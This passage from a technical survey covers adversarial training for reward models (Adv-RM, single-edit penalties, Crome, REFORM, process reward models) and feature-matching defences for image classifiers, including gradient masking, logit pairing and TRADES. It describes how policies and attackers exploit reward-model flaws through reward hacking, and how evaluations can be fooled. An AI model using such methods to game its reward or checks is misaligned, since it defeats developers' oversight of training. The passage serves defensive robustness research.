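A successful attack also supplies training data. The adversarial response and a better response to the same prompt form a comparison that the reward model gets wrong, and ordinary Bradley–Terry training can use it like any other. Adversarial training adds such comparisons to the data or penalises the errors directly. It needs no access to hidden states, so a defence that acts on them is justified only if it improves robustness more with similar compute, without ranking ordinary responses less accurately.

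The developer needs some assurance that the high-scoring response is bad, because a wrong label teaches the reward model a new error. The correction also has to generalize beyond the added examples, because a policy can exploit errors those examples don't cover.

### Adding the attacker's responses as rejected examples

Adv-RM's attacker generates responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues turn each response that passes their filter into a training pair, without human labelling. The adversarial response is the rejected one, and the chosen one is an ordinary response from the starting policy. To avoid choosing poor responses, they use only ordinary responses that the target scores above that policy's average.

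They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the responses that fooled it, and trained from scratch again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

Attacking each new model afresh matters because flaws vary from one training run to the next, and a retrained model might resist the old adversarial responses by luck. But the same kind of attack then both produces the training data and tests the result, and Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody tested the retrained models against standard attacks.

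The automatic labels were nearly always right in the synthetic setting, where the gold reward was lower for the adversarial response than for an ordinary one on 99 percent of training prompts. They would be less reliable for the two large Nemotron models. Based on human verdicts on those attacks, roughly one in five added pairs would have a wrong or undecided label.

In the synthetic setting, about 1,000 adversarial pairs produced the best policy, and larger amounts produced worse ones. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses resemble one another. This is plausible, since the attack tended to expose one characteristic flaw per target. Several thousand examples of missing punctuation, for instance, contain little more information than several hundred, but they make up a larger share of the training loss and could lead the reward model to give punctuation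 too much weight in ordinary answers.

The main benefit was a longer period of useful policy training. With real human comparisons and 8-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the reward model, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did best after about 80 steps. Policies trained against the hardened reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the ordinary one. In the synthetic setting, the clearest difference was that gold reward hardly fell after its peak, which was only slightly higher than before. Hardening therefore helps developers more if they can measure true quality only occasionally, because stopping late does less damage, than if they can measure it often and stop at the peak.

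The hardened model kept its accuracy on ordinary text. Its score on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. It gained about three points on difficult chat questions and lost about one on easy ones. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose between training checkpoints, so the 0.7-point rise is better evidence that accuracy was unchanged than that it improved.

The whole procedure, with two adversarial rounds, took 672 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Training a reward model takes 32 hours and training a policy takes 192. Each adversarial round adds another 224 hours because it requires training both a reward model and an attacker, which is also a policy.

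Retraining would not remove errors that both reward models share, however many rounds were run. With a weight of 10 on the second model, a response that both overrate by two standard deviations gives the attacker a reward of $2 - 20 = -18$, so training steers the attacker away from such responses. The attack's failure after two rounds therefore gives no information about shared errors. An ordinary policy is trained only on the target's score, so its training does not steer it away from these responses. A second reward model from another family, trained on other data, should share fewer errors with the target, although both may still have learned from annotators with the same habits.

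### Ensembles and borrowed responses

Before Adv-RM, researchers had already used disagreement between reward models, but during policy training. They rewarded the policy with the average score from an ensemble of several reward models, sometimes subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation so that responses the models disagreed on earned less. According to Bukharin and colleagues, these earlier studies found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. In their own comparison on real data, both versions of the ensemble gave less stable training than Adv-RM.

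A likely reason is that disagreement predicts quality only when it is large, so penalizing it adds noise while the policy still writes ordinary text. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to collect extreme cases, and the policy then trains against a single reward model. The ensemble still misses errors that all its members share.

Random-response augmentation (usually abbreviated RRM, for robust reward model), which Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no second reward model. It adds training pairs that rank a response to the prompt above one taken from a different prompt. Bukharin and colleagues also tried these mismatched responses as an attack. The responses never fooled the target in the synthetic setting, but training on them still competed strongly with Adv-RM in real policy training. A likely explanation is that a mismatched response can be long, fluent and neatly formatted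 but useless for the prompt, so the reward model can't do well on these pairs by rewarding style alone.

Adv-RM's training was still much more stable. This suggests that responses chosen because they fool the model provide a benefit that random ones do not, and a developer can use both. Borrowed responses take almost no effort to produce, but the method uses a lot of them. Bukharin and colleagues tried training sets two, three and five times the original size.

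### Penalising single edits during training

Tamber and colleagues avoid both the attacking policy and the question of which response is better. For each response $y$ in a training batch, they make a damaged copy $\tilde y$ with a single edit and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss if the copy scores higher than the original:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + w\,\big[\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)\big]^2$$

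This is a squared hinge penalty. It is zero if the edited copy scores the same as the original or lower, $0.25w$ if the copy scores 0.5 higher, and $w$ if it scores 1 higher. The rule applies equally to good and bad responses, because an answer with a typo should not score higher than the same answer without it. The rule assumes only that the edit does not improve the response.

They trained separate models on rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences.

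Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), perturbs the token embeddings instead of the text. It starts from a random perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, takes one gradient step that increases the Bradley–Terry loss, and projects $\delta$ back inside the limit if the step took it outside. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss under this perturbation. PGD comes from work on image classifiers, and perturbing embeddings is the closest textual equivalent of shifting every pixel slightly. The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to real tokens, so an attacker usually couldn't type the inputs the model is trained on.

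The last method is paraphrase training. A language model rewords each response, and the loss penalises the squared difference between the scores of the original and reworded responses.

Tamber and colleagues also combined the methods, leaving out paraphrasing because it had helped little. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model this way took about nine hours on four Nvidia H100 chips. It takes little compute mainly because single edits require no reinforcement learning.

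They trained each version at three strengths and defined medium strength as the one with the lowest loss on held-out ordinary comparisons. The table gives the results at medium strength. As before, an editing attack succeeds when the rejected response outscores the chosen one within 512 steps, and the average number of steps is in brackets. An inserted sentence succeeds when it raises the chosen response's score by any amount. Accuracy is the average over RewardBench 2 and a benchmark of human preferences.

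| Training method | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
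| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Accuracy barely changed under any method, so a reward model can gain this kind of robustness without becoming much less accurate. The attacks still succeeded more than half the time, but they needed up to about three times as many steps. This is roughly what training on single edits should achieve. The attack accumulates many small gains, and the penalty makes each gain smaller and rarer, but the attack can still accumulate them if it has enough steps.

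Training on HotFlip swaps also gave useful protection against rudimentary edits. Training on rudimentary edits protected less well against HotFlip, measured by success rate, but the average HotFlip attack still took nearly twice as many steps. Neither kind of training did much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack and, more surprisingly, protected the reward model against edits better than PGD did. This second effect did not appear in the search-ranking models that Tamber and colleagues trained the same way, so it may not hold for other reward models either.

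The masked-language-model swaps succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against every method. Some of these successes may be harmless because the swap really improved the response. Tamber and colleagues make a similar point about single swaps, many of which fit the context. A reward model should raise its score when a response really improves, so the ideal success rate on this test is unknown and probably not zero.

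PGD's weak result matters for methods borrowed from image classification, because resistance to small movements in a continuous space evidently carries over only partly to changes of actual words. Tamber and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, where 1 means that stronger training always made the attack harder. For HotFlip training, the correlations were 0.91 against rudimentary edits, 0.87 against HotFlip swaps and 0.72 against masked-language-model swaps. For PGD training, they were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.17 against the same three attacks, and stronger training had a very slight tendency to reduce robustness against inserted sentences.

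The strongest HotFlip training reduced attack success further than medium strength did, to 42 percent for HotFlip swaps and 30 percent for rudimentary edits, with accuracy at 62.8 percent. A new defence that beats only the medium settings may therefore do so only because it is weighted more heavily.

Adversarial training of the reward model modestly improved the policies trained against it. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against one hardened by combined adversarial training, then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. At the lighter of two KL penalties, the policy trained against the medium-strength hardened model won 46.3 percent of comparisons and lost 42.6 percent. At the heavier penalty, it won 46.1 percent and lost 39.9 percent. Its average advantage on the judge's scale from $-2$ to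 $2$ was 0.07 at the lighter penalty and 0.10 at the heavier one. The policies trained against hardened models also stayed closer to their starting point.

The hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model was also slightly more accurate, at 67.8 percent compared with 66.9 percent, which could account for part of the gain. But a more strongly hardened version, with an accuracy of 67.1 percent, produced equally good policies, so robustness probably contributed too. The runs don't show how the reward models behave under heavy optimisation, because even the policy trained against the ordinary reward model didn't collapse and finished clearly better than it started. Adv-RM's longer stable training is stronger evidence on that question, although the two methods have not been compared in the same experiment.

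### Other ways to obtain labelled failures

In mathematics, a program can often detect that a high-scoring response is bad, without relying on disagreement between reward models. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a process reward model and an attacker against each other. The attacker, which they call the generator, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution, and the process reward model classifies the new step as correct or incorrect. A rule-based checker then checks this classification by comparing the new step with the reference. It simplifies the algebra, evaluates expressions at test values, and checks units and the conditions of theorems.

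The generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and $-1$ for a step that is still correct. The process reward model gets 1 for a right verdict and $-1$ for a wrong one. The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the steps that the process reward model trains on are correct ones from the reference solutions. The rest come from the generator, including earlier versions of it so that the process reward model doesn't forget errors it has already learned to catch.

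The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, the chance of rolling a 2 is $2/6$ if the first roll was odd and $1/6$ if it was even. At first the generator miscounted the odd faces. By step 3,000 it calculated both chances correctly but weighted them equally, which gave $1/4$. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is $2/9$.

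Juneja and colleagues mostly tested the retrained process reward model by using it to guide other language models through problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier training method, but their results for five benchmarks and four language models give an unweighted average of 2.3. The gain was about 5 points on olympiad problems. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the new method was slightly worse on average. Training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for the earlier method.

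The reinforcement learning results are more relevant to reward hacking. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 86.8 percent on MATH500 when trained against the adversarially trained process reward model, 83.0 percent with the earlier process reward model, and 80.0 percent when the reward depended only on the final answer. On JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian entrance examinations, the scores were 58.6, 51.6 and 48.2 percent. So the policy evidently improved at mathematics, unlike the policies in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, whose rewards rose sharply while accuracy stayed near zero. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a longer run would have led to reward hacking.

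The checker removes the problem of shared errors but limits the search in another way, by accepting a rewritten step only if it is between half and twice as long as the original and similar in wording. The generator therefore gets no reward for the empty sentence that got the maximum score from the Qwen process reward model, so this training wouldn't cover it. The method also missed errors that the generator rarely produced, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. A larger generator improved results more than a larger process reward model did, which is consistent with the variety of errors being the limiting factor. Juneja and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game converges to an equilibrium, but they don't claim that training real networks finds it.

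Open-ended writing has no such checker, so *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. Its method, Crome, prompts the language model to identify the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse while the rest of the answer changes as little as possible. Crome then labels whichever version is better on that quality, such as the more accurate one, as the preferred answer.

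Crome also adds neutral pairs, and here it extends the idea of borrowed responses. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither is of any use. With $\Delta$ for the gap between their scores and $\sigma$ for the Bradley–Terry probability as a function of that gap, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

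The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If the reward model scores one useless answer above another because it is longer, the loss penalises the difference. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to identify length as the problem. A final filter keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. This filter is the only part of Crome that targets a particular model's errors.

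Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with random-response augmentation. A 9-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model was 79.1 percent accurate on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5 percent with random-response augmentation and 85.5 percent with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over random-response augmentation came from safety questions, where it scored 84.1 percent compared with 73.1 percent. Random-response augmentation did better on difficult chat questions, scoring 69.2 percent compared with Crome's 65.8 percent.

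The Crome paper measures robustness with reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. When the reward models compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, and an open model wrote the rewrites, ordinary training averaged 60.0 percent, borrowed responses 64.7 and Crome 67.9. The alterations are the same for every reward model, so the test measures resistance to common disturbances and gives little evidence of how well Crome would resist a search aimed at it.

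They also used the reward models for best-of-$n$ sampling, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 4 candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 28 percent of comparisons with the ordinary model's choice and lost 14 percent. With 32 candidates, it won 45 percent and lost 22 percent. The margin grew because ties became less common; Crome won 67 percent of the decided comparisons in both cases. Srivastava and colleagues read the growing margin as a sign of robustness to rare flaws, which turn up only in large samples, but the results fit a reward model that is simply better at ranking. Picking the best of 32 amounts to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats, well below the 6 to 10 nats that Gao and colleagues explored.

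REFORM, the method introduced in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, adds the responses from its steered search to the training data and labels them according to whether a well-behaved or a badly behaved policy wrote them. In one example, a user asked how to attack a financial institution's computers. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which the reward model scored at $-1.21$, compared with 2.08 for an answer that explained the attack. The new training pair ranks the refusal above that answer.

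REFORM runs this search only on the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these influence the reward model most. It keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the original response it is paired with, then trains a new model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reported training set grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. This increase equals two new pairs for every selected pair, which would mean that the filter rejected nothing, so the reported count may be from before filtering. Random-response augmentation used 340,296 pairs.

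The retrained models lost less accuracy on average than either alternative when another language model padded the responses or repeated, misspelled or capitalised harmful words. Only capitalisation caused a slightly larger loss than before. On unaltered text, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on Anthropic's data and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on a second safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be chance. Policies trained with the retrained reward models were about as harmless as before or slightly more so. As with Crome, nobody searched for new failures in the retrained models.

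In a side experiment, training the existing reward model further on the new pairs alone, instead of retraining it fully, reduced its accuracy on the second dataset from 68.8 to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the last hidden state raised this only to 52.3 percent. The new pairs apparently help only as a small addition to ordinary comparisons, which agrees with the harm that Bukharin and colleagues saw from adding too many.

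*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* does not present training on added examples as a complete defence. A search through text can't produce every variant of every failure. The paper suggests that strong guarantees would have to apply to the model's internal representations, where one region may correspond to many wordings.

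## How matching internal representations protects image classifiers

Researchers first tried to protect networks through their hidden states on image classifiers. The standard defence there is adversarial training, which minimises the loss of a network $f_\theta$ on pictures $x$ with labels $y$ under the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

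The attack is usually projected gradient descent, run for several steps on the image's pixels. Each step requires another pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as long as ordinary training.

Matching methods train the network on a second target in addition to the label. This target can be the hidden state of an already robust network, the network's own response to the unaltered image, or human judgements of which images look alike.

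### Features that a small change can flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the explanation of adversarial examples on which much of this work builds. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has made the worst change allowed:

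$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a picture has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, each on average 0.01 above its midpoint for one class and 0.01 below it for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. One value is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the average of all 3,072 has noise of only 0.0036, so it indicates the right class 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.02 in the wrong direction makes the average indicate the wrong class 99.7 percent of the time. Experiments commonly allow shifts of 8/255, or about 0.031, which people barely notice.

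Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. A new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after training on the original data and 10 percent for guessing. Only the alterations linked the pictures to their new labels, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures.

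In a second version, the new class depended on the old one, so each picture's visible content consistently indicated the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent.

Ilyas and colleagues also used hidden states to build a new training set. Let $g(x)$ be the hidden state of an adversarially trained network. For each training picture $x$, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels to minimise $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|$, producing a picture $x_r$ with nearly the same hidden state as $x$. Features that the robust network does not use still come mostly from the unrelated picture, so they no longer predict the label of $x$. Ordinary training on these "robustified" pictures produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's hidden states, the resulting network had almost no robustness. A robust network's hidden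 state therefore carries information that can make another network more robust.

The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that attackers can also construct perturbations that contain no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Matching a robust network's representations can steer a student away from non-robust features, but the student still has its own weights and can develop its own adversarial bugs.

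### Copying the hidden states of a robust teacher

Robust representation matching skips the step of building new pictures. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, train a teacher $T$ adversarially, freeze it, and then train a student $S$ on unaltered pictures with the loss

$$\lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(S(x),y\big) \;+\; \left[1-\frac{g_S(x)\cdot g_T(x)}{\|g_S(x)\|\,\|g_T(x)\|}\right]$$

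The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the label. The second is the cosine distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. This distance ignores the vectors' lengths, so the student only has to match the teacher's direction.

The weight $\lambda$ is small, 0.005 or 0.00005 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. If it were zero, the student's last layer would never learn to turn hidden states into labels, because the matching term doesn't involve that layer. Adversarial accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack, stayed roughly level for $\lambda$ between 0.00005 and 0.01. The student became less robust above that range, where the label loss dominated, and classified even unaltered pictures badly below it.

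Vaishnavi and colleagues match the penultimate layer, which feeds the final classification layer, for two reasons. First, an accurate teacher's outputs add little information because they are close to the labels, whereas the hidden state has hundreds of dimensions. Second, matching requires vectors of equal length. One added layer can fix a mismatch at the penultimate layer, but matching earlier layers could require changes throughout the network.

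The methods were compared by training ResNet50, a fairly large image network, with two smaller networks as teachers. The attacker could change a CIFAR-10 picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 1, which is about 4.6/255 per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.

| Training method | Teacher | Accuracy without attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 83.0% | 48.5% |
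| Robust representation matching | VGG11 | 78.5% | 47.2% |
| Robust representation matching | ResNet18 | 80.8% | 46.2% |
| Matching the teacher's outputs | VGG11 | 80.1% | 20.9% |
| Matching the teacher's outputs | ResNet18 | 83.7% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary training on robustified pictures | VGG11 | 74.6% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary training on robustified pictures | ResNet18 | 80.5% | 1.2% |

The student was trained without any attacked pictures, yet it came within about two points of adversarial training. A ResNet50 trained on robustified pictures reached 21.8 percent at half the attack distance, so those pictures gave some protection against weaker attacks. Their failure at the full distance therefore contradicts Ilyas and colleagues less than it seems to.

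Only part of the speed gain comes from matching itself. In a separate comparison with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, standard adversarial training took 1,808 minutes and matching took about 31, a 58-fold difference. But the matching runs also used faster arithmetic and a better learning-rate schedule. Adversarial training with the same improvements took 193 minutes, so matching was about 6 times faster, or 2.7 times if the teacher's own training is included. Accuracy under attack was 48.7 to 49.3 percent with matching and 50.5 percent with the faster adversarial training. Accuracy without an attack was 3 to 8 points lower with matching.

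On Restricted-ImageNet, which has larger pictures in nine broad classes, matching lost more. The teacher was AlexNet, an older and simpler network.

| Student | Method | Accuracy without attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Adversarial training | 95.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet50 | Robust representation matching | 88.2% | 67.9% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial training | 92.4% | 80.9% |
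| VGG16 | Robust representation matching | 87.9% | 73.3% |

Matching was 18 times faster for ResNet50 and 12 times faster for VGG16, not counting the time to train the teacher. The AlexNet teacher's adversarial accuracy was 75.2 percent, and both students scored below that, although adversarial training would have taken them well above it. A weak teacher is quick to train, but a larger student apparently gains little from its size when it copies that teacher's hidden states.

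Even with a strong teacher, a much simpler student ends up less robust. On CIFAR-10, students of a ResNet50 teacher reached 47.5 percent accuracy under attack when they were also ResNet50s, 40.6 percent as ResNet18s and only 23.7 percent as VGG11s. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler networks struggle to learn a complex teacher's robust features. But VGG11 reached 47.7 percent when they trained it adversarially, although against a slightly different attack, so lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. VGG11 can evidently learn robust features but has trouble reproducing ResNet50's.

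All these adversarial accuracies come from AutoPGD, an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. They are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. The low accuracies for matching a teacher's outputs show how much the results can depend on a single attack setting.

### Why copying outputs looked robust

Knowledge distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A classifier computes these from its logits, the raw scores $z_i$ for the classes:

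$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

The temperature $t$ is normally 1. Distillation uses a higher temperature, which makes the probabilities more even, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled an adversarially trained teacher using only unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The teacher's adversarial accuracy was 44.5 percent, and its two students reached 40.1 and 38.2 percent. Students of a teacher trained without adversarial examples scored zero. Even on CIFAR-10, the method was unreliable. A more robust teacher, at 56.6 percent, produced a student with 21.7 percent, and another teacher's student had only 5.5 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the teacher's adversarial accuracy was 28.4 percent and the student's was 1.3 percent.

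Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, shows how distillation can mislead an evaluation. It trains a student at a high temperature $t$ and then runs it at temperature 1. To produce confident probabilities during training, the student must make its logits about $t$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that at $t = 100$ the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

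If the logits of two classes would normally differ by 5, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that gap has size $1/(1+e^{5})$, or about 0.0067. If training at $t = 30$ has stretched the gap to 150, the gradient at temperature 1 is about $10^{-65}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then has no direction to follow, although an equally small change to the picture would still fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking.

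Dividing the logits by $t$ before computing the gradient fixes this. With this change and two smaller adjustments, Carlini and Wagner got handwritten digits misclassified as a chosen wrong digit 96.4 percent of the time, up from 0.45 percent with the original attack, by changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three further attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

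Vaishnavi and colleagues found the same problem when they reproduced distillation from a robust teacher, training the students at temperature $t = 30$. The students looked about as robust as Goldblum and colleagues had reported when attacked at temperature 1, but fell to the 20.9 and 2.8 percent in the table above when attacked at the training temperature.

The original 38 to 40 percent may still reflect some real robustness, because the networks and the attack limits were different. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled their ordinary teacher at $t = 30$, and their attack still reduced its students' accuracy to zero, so the temperature alone did not stop that attack. But the results suggest that output distillation on unaltered pictures is a poor way to transfer robustness. The main method of Goldblum and colleagues works better. It attacks the student during training and teaches it to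 reproduce, on the attacked picture, the teacher's output for the clean one. One such student reached 50.2 percent, above its teacher's 44.5 percent.

### Pairing a picture with its attacked version

A network can also serve as its own reference. If a perturbation shouldn't change the label, it arguably shouldn't change what the network computes either. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that penalises the distance between the logits for a clean picture $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde x$:

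$$L_{\mathrm{train}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures in a batch. Logits are only one layer beyond the hidden state, and Kannan and colleagues hoped that the penalty would guide the network towards better internal representations. Ordinary adversarial training treats $\tilde x$ as another picture of a dog, for example, and gives the network no information that it is nearly the same picture as $x$.

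Reported adversarial accuracy on ImageNet rose from 3.9 to 27.9 percent under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 16/255 and aimed for a chosen wrong class. Gains on simpler data were smaller, from 93.2 to 96.4 percent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 44.4 to 46.9 percent on photographs of house numbers.

Kannan and colleagues also paired random clean pictures, usually from different classes, and in another variant penalised large logits. Both methods seemed to give considerable robustness with little downside. In hindsight this was a warning sign, because making the logits for a cat and a truck more alike does not specifically train the network to stop using non-robust features, but it does distort the numbers from which an attack computes its gradient.

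In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model for up to 1,000 steps, or until the attack stopped improving. The original evaluation had used up to 10 steps. The longer attack made the model choose the attacker's target class 98.6 percent of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0.6 percent. The loss around individual pictures was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, so gradient steps took longer to reach a misclassification but still reached one. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The test therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it only casts doubt on the published figures.

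Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own models on smaller datasets and varied the attack's step size, number of steps and random starting points. On MNIST, the penalty on large logits seemed to give 70.6 percent adversarial accuracy under the usual settings. Accuracy fell to 39.0 percent with larger and more numerous steps, and to 5.0 percent with 10,000 random restarts. For models trained by pairing random clean pictures, it fell from 62.4 to 4.1 percent.

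Pairing clean pictures with attacked ones made the networks more robust. The table shows adversarial accuracy under the strongest attack tested, for networks trained on batches in which half or all of the pictures were attacked.

| Dataset | Half attacked | Half attacked, with pairing | All attacked | All attacked, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
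| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing gave a few extra points when half of each batch was clean, and almost none when the network trained only on attacked pictures. Each figure comes from 1,000 test pictures, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The pattern may be because pairing makes up for the weaker adversarial signal in a half-clean batch. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining gain was real or another effect of the distorted loss.

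### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived a similar penalty from theory. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of pictures it gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. Their method, TRADES, minimises

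$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term reduces the natural error, and the second limits the boundary error by keeping predictions stable around each picture.

TRADES differs from logit pairing mainly in its attack. Logit pairing finds the change to an image that most damages the prediction of the label, then pulls the logits of the original and altered images together. TRADES finds the change that moves the output furthest and penalises that same movement. It also measures the movement with a type of classification loss for which a theorem bounds the error, instead of a plain distance between logits.

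On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, TRADES at $1/\lambda = 6$ reached 56.6 percent accuracy under attack and 84.9 percent without an attack, compared with 47.0 and 87.3 percent for standard adversarial training. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.4 percent, a much smaller drop than for logit pairing. At $1/\lambda = 1$, TRADES scored 49.1 percent under attack and 88.6 percent without, so developers can adjust $\lambda$ to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

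Even TRADES can mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. Each network was tested with a ten-step gradient attack and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one needing no gradients. A normal run was 24.4 percent accurate under the gradient attack and 20.3 percent under AutoAttack, while an unstable run was 28.7 and 10.4 percent accurate. A developer who used only the gradient attack would therefore have picked the unstable network, which was about half as accurate under AutoAttack.

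Seven of ten runs were unstable at $1/\lambda = 3$ with batches of 256 images, and none were at $1/\lambda = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. Li and colleagues trace it to the objective, in which the attack pushes clean and perturbed outputs apart and training pulls them back together. The network can satisfy this objective by making its loss surface so rugged that the training attack no longer finds the harmful changes. In some unstable epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Any method that trains a network to look stable to one particular attack could fail this way.

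### Matching human perception

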